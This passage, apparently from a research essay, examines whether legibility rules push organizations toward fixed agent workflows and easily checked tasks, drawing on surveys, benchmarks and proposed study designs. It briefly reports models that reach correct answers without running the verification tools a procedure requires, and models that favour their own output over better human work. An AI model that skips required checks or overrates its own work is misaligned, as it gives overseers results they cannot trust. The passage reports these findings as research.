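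Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing what to prove and how to model the system. Their employer sells verification services, but evidence from another part of the project supports their argument. OpenNET reports that Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The researchers still had to run more than 1.7 million random programs on both this interpreter and the standard version of Python to compare them. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases.

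A bank could use the same approach for the software that sends refunds, and let the most capable model write it without restrictions on how. But the bank can't write a theorem about whether a customer made a transfer or whether a borrower will recover. If regulators accepted proofs and tests in place of readable steps, banks would have less reason to choose weaker systems, so the architecture effect would shrink. The task effect might grow, because these checks work best where people can state exactly what a right answer is.

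## How deployed agents are built, and why

Outcome tests and permission limits could let an organization use an agent that plans its own work, even if nobody could follow each step. Most teams that deployed agents in 2025 still set the order of the steps themselves. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and collected 306 survey responses between April and November of that year for *Measuring Agents in Production*.

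### What teams built

Of the 306 responses, 86 were about agents in production or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some of the percentages come from very few people.

| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows a fixed workflow | 80% | 20 case studies |
| It runs at most 10 steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| It runs fewer than 5 steps before a person steps in | 47% | 60 survey answers |
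| People evaluate its work | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another language model evaluates its work | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| It works in finance and banking | 44% | 69 survey answers |
| Core technical performance is the top challenge | 38% | 29 survey answers |
| Compliance and user trust is the top challenge | 17% | 29 survey answers |
| Transparency and governance is the top challenge | 3% | 29 survey answers |

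Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent moved code to a new version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It worked in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the live system, and its code had to pass automated checks before it could go live.

The study by Pan and colleagues is evidence of simple designs around strong models. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, and ten named versions of Claude or GPT that were among the best at the time. Teams said that running a model cost very little compared with the experts whose time it saved. A few teams used open models because regulation stopped them from sharing sensitive data. A rule can therefore push an organization toward a weaker model even when the rule has nothing to do with whether anyone can follow the agent.

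### An agent that seeks insurance approval

One of the 20 agents helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a treatment. It always performs the same three tasks in the same order. If a doctor ordered a knee scan, its work might go like this:

1. **Coverage lookup.** The agent finds that the patient's plan covers the scan but requires approval first.
2. **Review of medical necessity.** It compares the patient's notes with the insurer's criteria, which include six weeks of physiotherapy.
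3. **Risk identification.** It warns that the notes mention physiotherapy without giving dates, so the insurer may refuse.

A nurse can then fix the gap before sending the request. Another model gives each of the agent's responses a confidence score. The team sends low-confidence cases to experts, who also check a random sample of the rest.

The order is easy to follow, but the second step still depends on how the model reads the notes. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes a stricter design that turns an insurer's coverage rules into ordinary code and uses a model only to extract clinical facts. A reviewer could see which rule the scan did not meet, but not why the model took "PT x6" to mean six sessions instead of six weeks.

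As with disputed payments, a fixed order can miss what its designers didn't foresee, such as a patient who changed insurers last week. The team could still have had several reasons to fix the order. It handles medical records, and its contract stops the model's provider from training on them. Mistakes are also hard to find, because the team learns of them only through financial losses or delayed approvals. But the order may simply be the one staff already followed. Pan and colleagues think many teams adapted an existing business process. If this team did too, neither regulation nor reliability would fully explain the design.

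### Reliability or regulation?

Pan and colleagues conclude that teams choose simple designs to make agents reliable. Among the 29 people who ranked their challenges, the top challenge was technical performance (which includes reliability) for 11, compliance and user trust for five, and transparency and governance (which includes explainability) for one. In interviews, teams said they limited the number of steps because problems were complex, plans varied from run to run, and long runs took time. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) likewise attributes simple designs to gaps in what models could do.

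Finance also ranks among the leading users of agents, so heavy regulation evidently hasn't kept them out of the industry. But an agent that answers a bank's IT questions also counts as use in finance, and it may face few of the rules that apply to lending.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. With 29 answers, the true share that puts technical performance first could plausibly be from 23% to 56%, and the share for compliance from 8% to 35%. Some legibility work is also counted outside compliance. Tracking versions for auditability falls under data and model integrity, and testing falls under system integration, so a team that struggled to satisfy its auditors might not have chosen compliance.

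A requirement can also shape an agent's design and then stop being a challenge. If a bank adopts a fixed workflow to satisfy its auditors, the auditors may stop complaining while the agent still makes mistakes. Its engineers would then truthfully rank reliability as their top challenge. Software buyers may see more of the pressure from such requirements. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a survey by the software marketplace G2, 54% of respondents called risk and liability the biggest constraint on scaling AI. That answer is still ambiguous, since an organization may fear liability because its agent is unreliable.

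The larger problem is that Pan and colleagues studied agents that teams had managed to deploy. Suppose 100 organizations try an open-ended agent. Fifty give up because it makes too many mistakes, 30 give up because they can't document its behaviour well enough for a regulator, and 20 deploy it. A survey of those 20 would miss both groups that gave up, and the challenges it recorded would be little help in judging which group was larger.

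*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) describes one stalled project, drawing on interviews about software development with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. A company that works under safety rules had built a group of agents to assess risks. The agents broke malfunction scenarios into parts, judged how severe each one was and produced a table of requirements. The company kept the system experimental because safety work required documented limits on its behaviour, which a non-deterministic system could not provide.

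This is close to the example that the third premise of the architecture effect requires, an organization that turned down a capable system because it could not account for that system. However, Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues do not report that the agents were more accurate than the company's existing method. The company also needed evidence about the whole system, so a readable account of each run might not have been enough.

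The case also shows why the two motives are hard to separate. One participant said that in safety work you need to know a tool's bugs and weaknesses before you can use it. That is a regulatory requirement, but its purpose is reliability. When a team says it wants "controllability", it may want fewer errors, something to show an inspector, or both. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) separates the motives more clearly. It calls variation between runs a "hard blocker" in regulated work such as credit risk, where people want a predictable procedure even if the answer would be right without one.

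### Is the fixed design weaker?

If a fixed workflow is at least as accurate as an open-ended agent, an organization has good reason to choose the workflow even without a legibility requirement. Fixed workflows seem to have been at least as accurate on many tasks with the models of 2025. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) built workflows by hand for 19 tasks. They then gave the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the same tools and let it choose its own steps.

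The workflows averaged 0.64 out of 1 and cost $0.70 per 100 cases, compared with 0.56 and $1.66 for the open-ended agents. The workflows scored higher on 12 of the 19 tasks and cost less on all of them. They scored much higher on questions about financial data (0.75 against 0.32) but slightly lower on retail customer service (0.52 against 0.56). The researchers had spent about six weeks designing and tuning the workflows, while the open-ended agents used a default prompt. That favours the workflows, though a company deploying one would usually tune it too.

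Whether a fixed workflow performs better can depend on the strength of the model. *OOPMAS* (2026) compares a fixed workflow with a system that writes new agents and a new workflow for each question. With the small model GPT-5-nano, that system scored 51.0%, below the fixed workflow's 65.4%, because the model's code was too unreliable. With GPT-5.2, it scored 92.4%, about 27 points above the fixed workflow.

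*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal when agents followed written directions through simulated buildings. The study ran the same models in two published workflows, SmartWay and O2C-Nav, and in a simple loop where the model decided when to look, move and stop. The table shows the share of 100 routes completed in each setup, with the loop results averaged over three runs.

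| Model | Model chooses its steps | SmartWay | O2C-Nav |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 49% | 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7% | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 65% | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 62% | 62% |

Fable 5.1 lost 21 points in either workflow. The workflows also used a trained component that suggests places to walk to, but this probably didn't cause the loss, because Opus 5.5 still completed 83.7% of routes when it had to choose among that component's suggestions without the rest of the workflow. The gap may be a different size in office work, since deciding a disputed payment is very different from finding a kitchen. But a workflow that helps a weak model may hold back a strong one, and a team that designed its workflow around a 2025 model could lose more accuracy each time it upgrades.

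*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) tests legibility more closely by keeping the procedure the same and changing only how much freedom the agent has. It reports 15,475 trials across 13 kinds of business task, such as classifying dangerous goods. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure and chose how to carry it out. In the other, a server released one instruction at a time and waited for the model to report what it had done, which left a record of every step.

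The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 percentage points of accuracy when they had to work step by step. The smallest model gained 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. In the earlier invoice example, the workflow made six more errors per hundred cases than the open-ended agent, so the loss measured here is smaller but not trivial. The stepwise design also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. Kumar and colleagues' workflows were cheaper, probably because they gave each model call only part of the case and replaced some calls with ordinary code. The cost of a legible design therefore depends on how engineers build it.

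The accuracy figures in these trials include correct answers that the model reached without doing the work. On one task resembling a bank's checks on a new business customer, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that used none of the prescribed verification tools. Enforcing the steps reduced that share to between 0% and 8%. A bank that must make those checks can't accept an answer without them, even if it is right.

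Schabert and Peters therefore also counted only correct answers from runs in which the model used at least half of the expected tools. By that measure, the smallest model gained 6.5 points from enforced steps, two of the three larger models showed no clear change, and the third lost 2.9 points. However, the measure is lenient. Two of the larger models used the full set of expected tools less often with enforced steps.

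The results also varied widely by task. Averaged over the four models, enforced steps raised the score for detecting fake traffic by 39.8 points, because models given the whole procedure often failed to follow it. They lowered the score for classifying videos by 21.6 points, because that procedure branches and a model that sees one step at a time can't look ahead. The architecture effect should therefore do the most harm when a strong model handles a procedure with many branches, and may do none when a small model works through a checklist.

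An organization also can't tell from accuracy alone which agent will be cheaper to oversee. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluates 16 agent systems on 750 cases and calculates how much human review each needs to reach a reliability target. One system using GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and needed review of 39.2% of cases, while one using Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time and needed review of 29.6%. At $25 a review, as in the earlier example of hardship claims, the slightly more accurate system would cost $2.40 more per claim to review.

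### Did agents get more freedom in 2026?

If teams had fixed agents' steps in advance mainly because models were unreliable, they would likely have loosened control as models improved, with regulated firms doing so about as quickly as others.

Programmers loosened their control over coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works in each turn before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise was steady across model releases, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it, along with the models' abilities.

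Inexperienced users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. On Anthropic's service for developers, people were involved in some way in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex, where approving each step is least practical.

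Anthropic says there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But that estimate is for a 50% success rate, which few organizations would accept, so some of the gap may reflect reasonable caution.

Software for building agents changed in the same direction. According to *Harness as a Language* (2026), many earlier frameworks helped developers hard-code a workflow, while more recent ones start from a loop in which the model decides what to do next. The paper argues that hand-designed workflows become rigid when their assumptions fail.

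Some teams instead moved from agents to fixed workflows, mostly to save money. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a production system that lets agents work out how to solve a problem, then turns proven solutions into workflows. An agent that plans its work uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments) on a task. A workflow that calls a model only at certain stages uses 1,000 to 5,000, and one made entirely of ordinary code uses none.

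*Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (2026) reports a similar change in a commercial product that builds connections between software systems. Its developers replaced an open-ended agent with a more structured design, which cut costs by 49% in October 2026 and by 74% in a comparison three weeks later. By November, nearly all the results from both designs were acceptable, and on November 16 the structured one became the version customers get. These teams built more predictable systems without a regulator requiring it. Attributing every fixed workflow at a regulated firm to regulation would therefore overstate regulation's effect on architecture.

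Other designs combine a capable model with fixed checks. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines n8n, a platform where people connect software services. In one example, a model extracts the supplier and the amount due from a document. Ordinary code then looks for duplicates, compares the result with a database and sends some cases to a person. Such designs are probably overrepresented on n8n, because its users go there to build workflows.

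It is less clear whether regulated firms fell behind. Camunda's *State of Agentic Orchestration and Automation 2026* (2026), a survey of 125 senior leaders in banking and financial services, found that 75% of their organizations used agents but only 12% of use cases had reached production in the previous year. Camunda sells software for coordinating agents, so it has an interest in describing this gap as a problem. The figures also don't distinguish projects delayed by regulation from projects that never worked. In the G2 survey, 77% of respondents kept sensitive work "assistive-only" with mandatory human approval, while 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised. Neither result compares regulated and unregulated firms that give agents similar work.

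Better models may not remove a regulated firm's reason for fixing the steps its agent follows. When Schabert and Peters tested four models on checks of business customers, the strongest model skipped the verification tools in 48% of its correct answers, close to the highest rate among the four. A bank that has to make those checks might accept a lower score to be sure that its agent made them.

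## Which tasks organizations give to agents, and why

An auditor can tell from a log whether an agent ran the required checks on a new business customer, but not whether it treated a struggling borrower fairly. If legibility requirements affect which tasks organizations give to agents, organizations that face them should give agents more work like checking business customers, and less like deciding hardship claims, than similar organizations that don't. Several large datasets show what agents do, but they don't record how hard the work is to check or whether a rule requires an explanation. They can show that agents are used more for easily checked tasks, but not whether legibility requirements are the reason.

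### What agents do

For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic classified 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its service for developers in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, so agents mostly did work in which people could undo mistakes if they noticed them.

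Counting tool calls exaggerates the share of software work, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 calls to fix a program, while agents doing other work make ten calls per task. If software accounts for half of all calls, it accounts for only about 5% of finished tasks.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, counts conversations. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that coding made up 35% of one million conversations in February 2026. *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that scientists used Claude most often for data analysis, although the scientists Anthropic surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

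| Source | Sample | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Business use through the service for developers | 77% of uses follow a pattern of automation, against about 50% in the chat app |
| Anthropic, February 2026 data | Conversations in the chat app | The ten most common tasks make up 19%, down from 24% in November 2025 |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Work conversations in the chat app and Cowork, an agent for office tasks | Documents and reports 20%, explanations 9%, email drafts 7%, analyses and summaries 6% |
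| EconoTimes, November 2026 | 207,049 research sessions | Data analysis 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of sessions with Claude Code |

Anthropic estimates that researchers spend 27.6% of their working time on data analysis, and its share of their Claude Code use is about 1.7 times as large. An analysis is usually easier to check than an idea for a new experiment, because a colleague can rerun it. Most of these researchers probably didn't have to explain an agent's steps to anyone, so this heavier use for data analysis can arise without a legibility requirement.

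All of these figures come from one company, whose users are unusual. In the survey that accompanied the June report, about 30% of some 9,700 respondents worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

Official surveys cover a broader range of firms but give less detail about tasks. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, but that doesn't show what they use it for. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed about 120 British financial firms in 2024 and found that 75% used AI. Only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The firms rated 62% of uses as low in materiality, meaning importance to the firm, and 16% as high. The survey came too early to cover many agents, and it didn't measure how hard the work was to check.

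### How much of the work is cheap to check

No dataset sorts agents' work by how much effort it takes to check, so any figure for the share that is easy to check is a rough guess. Software is likely to be easy to check, because a computer can run thousands of tests on it in minutes. On that basis, up to half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample were for work that a machine could at least partly check.

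People still have to review much of that code, however. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms using 300 million records of engineers' work, such as code changes and calendar events. Because the firms adopted coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare recent adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. Agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' software output rose by less because code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The share of agents' work that takes little effort to check is therefore probably well below half.

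Office work seems no easier to check. The four most common outputs of work conversations in the June report add up to 42%, and none usually comes with an automatic test. A manager can judge a draft email in a minute but might need an afternoon to check the figures and reasoning in a long report.

The June report also rates how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude had the least autonomy in calculations and translations, and the most when it built apps, websites, games and presentations. The scale provides little evidence for or against the task effect, because it mostly reflects how many choices a request leaves open. Calculations are easy to check, so their low rating looks like the opposite of the task effect, but a request for the sum of a column leaves nothing to decide. A request for a presentation leaves more choices open, and the person who made it can still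 check the result by looking through the slides.

How much freedom people give an agent also depends on the product they use. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat app and Cowork, but a single prompt in Claude Code. Checking the post takes about as much effort either way, so people can give an agent far more freedom even when the task is no easier to check.

Companies run short of time to check agents' work, even where no law requires them to check it. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on 66 interviews about AI at 58 companies that use Claude. In *Anthropic Asked 58 Customers Where AI Paid Off* (2026), AI Founders sums up the evidence on nearly 300 deployments, saying they are limited more by the people who review the output than by the model. These companies had all chosen to buy Claude, so they may have fewer doubts about it than most.

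Anthropic has the same difficulty. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents worked about six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools that make agents' work more visible. In Anthropic's earlier study of its staff, most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work, and they kept checking high-stakes work closely.

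This evidence supports part of the argument for the task effect, because it shows that the effort of checking work limits what people hand over to agents. It also supports the rival explanation that organizations would prefer easily checked work anyway, since Anthropic's employees built their tools because they couldn't keep up with the agents, without an auditor asking for them.

### Models learn best where checking is automatic

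How easily a task can be checked also affects how good agents become at it. In reinforcement learning, a developer can have a model write a thousand programs, run each one against a set of tests and reward those that pass, without anyone reading the code. To train a model on hardship claims in the same way, the developer would need to know which decisions were right, and finding out could take an expert's time or a year of waiting. Models therefore tend to improve fastest at tasks with automatic checks, which are often also the cheapest for an organization to audit.

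An organization that cared only about capability could seem to be avoiding work it can't audit, if agents also tend to do that work badly. Suppose it has 100 tasks, and it automates 80% of those that agents do well and 20% of those they do badly, regardless of how hard the results are to check.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do the task well | 36 of 45 automated | 4 of 5 automated |
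| Agents do the task badly | 1 of 5 automated | 9 of 45 automated |
| Total | 37 of 50 (74%) | 13 of 50 (26%) |

The organization automates easily checked tasks nearly three times as often as other tasks, although ease of checking did not affect its decisions. A researcher could discover that it had no effect only by comparing tasks that agents do equally well, and each of those comparisons relies on a group of just five tasks.

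Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that a "growing chasm" separates AI's performance on verifiable tasks from its performance on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify, and that AI has improved rapidly on those. When agents attempted open-ended research in their own project, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is an early result from one field, and the essay announces a new research organization founded partly on this view.

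The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

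A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Benchmarks can hide large differences in open-ended work because they usually need answers that are easy to grade. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which would make them poor judges of open-ended work.

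It is less clear whether the gap is still growing. If Epoch kept its tasks and grading the same, Anthropic's best model gained about 17 points between the two tests. Developers can also have experts write detailed grading criteria for open-ended work and train models to meet them. If this succeeds, agents could become good at tasks that still take a lot of work to check, and the task effect would be much easier to detect.

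### When skill and ease of checking diverge

A developer training a model needs many old cases with known outcomes, while a reviewer auditing it needs to know whether today's decision is right. For example, a lender may have ten years of loans that borrowers either repaid or didn't. A developer can use them to reward a model automatically for accurate predictions, but nobody can check today's approval until the borrower has had time to default.

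Models can learn underwriting well even though individual decisions are hard to check. Banks have adopted machine learning more slowly for underwriting than for fraud detection, which is consistent with the type of task affecting adoption. Poor accuracy can't easily explain the difference, though the faster feedback on fraud might.

Other examples are hard to find because someone has to pay for a thorough check before anyone knows that an agent does the work well. A hospital might ask three specialists to reassess 500 old cases and learn that its agent agrees with them as often as they agree with each other, but checking every new case that way would be far too expensive. If the hospital then left the agent unused, it could rule out poor performance as the reason. A hospital that never ran the test might be avoiding the agent because it can't explain the agent's decisions, or because it doesn't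 know whether they are good.

Epoch's experience with charts shows the opposite combination, in which the work is easy to judge but the model did it badly. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a graphic so crowded with information that it communicated poorly. A designer could see this at a glance, but the model still wasn't useful for the task. For a simpler type of chart, Fable 5.1 usually gave an acceptable result on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. Both kinds of chart are easy to judge, so the model's capability probably explains why it was useful for only one of them.

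An easy check helps only if someone does it. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have looked up each case in a few minutes, but they filed the brief without doing so.

Organizations also automate work that is very hard to check. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a tool from the hospital software supplier Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor suspected an infection. The essay argues that complex models make such mistakes hard to catch, which helps explain why simple models remain common in high-stakes prediction.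 Epic's tool was a predictive model, not an agent, but hospitals relied on it even though it was hard to validate.

One team put into production an agent that prepares requests for insurers' approval, even though its mistakes are hard to find. The team added expert review, so the difficulty of checking the agent's work seems to have affected the design more than the decision to automate.

Some tasks have parts that are easy to check and parts that are hard to check. *An AI Store Manager Helped Fire a Human Worker* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes an AI agent that recommended firing a worker for repeated lateness. Anyone can check the lateness against a timesheet, but it is much harder to establish whether dismissal was fair or whether a warning would have solved the problem. An organization might approve the recommendation because the facts behind it are accurate, even though those facts don't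 determine whether the worker should be fired.

These cases are evidence against a strong form of the task effect, in which organizations leave hard-to-check work to people. They don't show whether organizations would automate more of it if nobody asked for explanations. Journalists and researchers are also more likely to write about a tool that failed than about a project a compliance department quietly stopped.

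### How to isolate the effect of rules

Measuring a rule's effect requires comparing organizations that face it with similar organizations that don't. No published study appears to have done this for AI agents. Chen and Stratton's comparison comes closest in method, but it measures the effect of adopting agents rather than the effect of a requirement to explain them.

In April 2026, new US guidance on model risk left out AI agents, which gave banks less reason to validate them. The guidance never applied to nonbank lenders, so a researcher could compare how the two groups' use of agents changed. Banks might also be catching up with other lenders in general, so the researcher would take the difference between the groups' changes on tasks that are hard to check and subtract the same difference on easily checked tasks.

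| Share of tasks given to agents | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to check, banks | 10% | 24% | 14 points |
| Hard to check, other lenders | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| Easy to check, banks | 45% | 61% | 16 points |
| Easy to check, other lenders | 50% | 65% | 15 points |

Banks gained 4 points more than other lenders on the hard tasks and 1 point more on the easy ones, so the estimated effect of the change is 3 points. A simple before-and-after comparison of banks would have given an estimate of 14 points.

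This estimate could still be misleading. Much stronger models came out during the same months, and banks may have adopted them for different tasks or at a different speed. A bank whose own policy still requires validation would change little in the short run. The OCC also issued its framework for examiners in November, so only about seven months separate the two changes.

A researcher could also compare banks just above and just below $30 billion in assets, the size above which the agencies expect the guidance to matter most. The guidance doesn't cover agents at a bank of any size, but a larger bank has more reason to validate its statistical models, which makes agents and written rules relatively cheaper. This comparison is therefore a better test of the architecture effect than of the task effect.

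The comparison would also need more banks than probably exist near the line. With ten banks on each side, and about half of them using agents for a given task, the two groups would have to differ by roughly 44 percentage points before a researcher could be reasonably confident that the gap was not due to chance. The line also doesn't separate the groups cleanly, because the guidance may matter to some smaller banks too.

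A researcher could hold the company and the agent constant by comparing how one multinational screens job applicants in Ohio and in Bavaria. But the EU AI Act's duties for hiring systems don't apply until December 2027, so a difference found today could come from the GDPR, German works councils, the language of the applications or early preparation for the new rules. It would be better to record what companies automate now and compare it with what they automate in 2028.

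American companies also have their own reasons to keep records, since agents' logs can become evidence in court. Robinson (2026), in *When the agent becomes a witness*, stresses that plaintiffs have not waited for the Act to sue. The comparison would therefore measure the effect of making requirements stricter, not of introducing them.

Banks and other lenders must both tell applicants why they were refused credit, but only banks fall under the guidance on model risk. Comparing what the two groups automate could therefore help isolate the guidance's effect. However, they also differ in their customers, funding and age of software, any of which could affect what they automate. Existing research describes how their credit models differ but doesn't establish why.

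In the United States, software that reads human X-rays generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, while software that reads animals' X-rays needs no approval before sale. The images are similarly difficult to check, so a large gap in adoption would suggest that regulation matters. But the gap would not show the effect of legibility alone, because clearance mostly concerns safety and accuracy. Adoption could also differ because mistakes are usually more serious for human patients than for animals.

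A company could test whether requiring reasons for agents' decisions changes which tasks its teams automate. If it has forty teams, it could choose twenty at random and require them to file reasons for every decision their agents make. After six months, it could compare which tasks the two groups had automated. With random assignment, differences in model quality or staff would be unlikely to explain the result. Teams might behave differently if they knew the requirement was temporary, and the result might not hold at other companies. A company that already plans to introduce such a policy could start with a random half of its teams at little extra cost.

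All these designs need a measure of how hard a task's results are to check, and that measure can't depend on what organizations chose to automate. Without one, a researcher might classify invoices as easy to check because companies have already automated them. Anthropic (2026) introduced measures of task complexity, autonomy, success, skills and purpose in its January report, but not of checking difficulty. A researcher could measure it by giving specialists fifty finished examples of each task, some with planted errors, and recording how long they take and how many errors they find.
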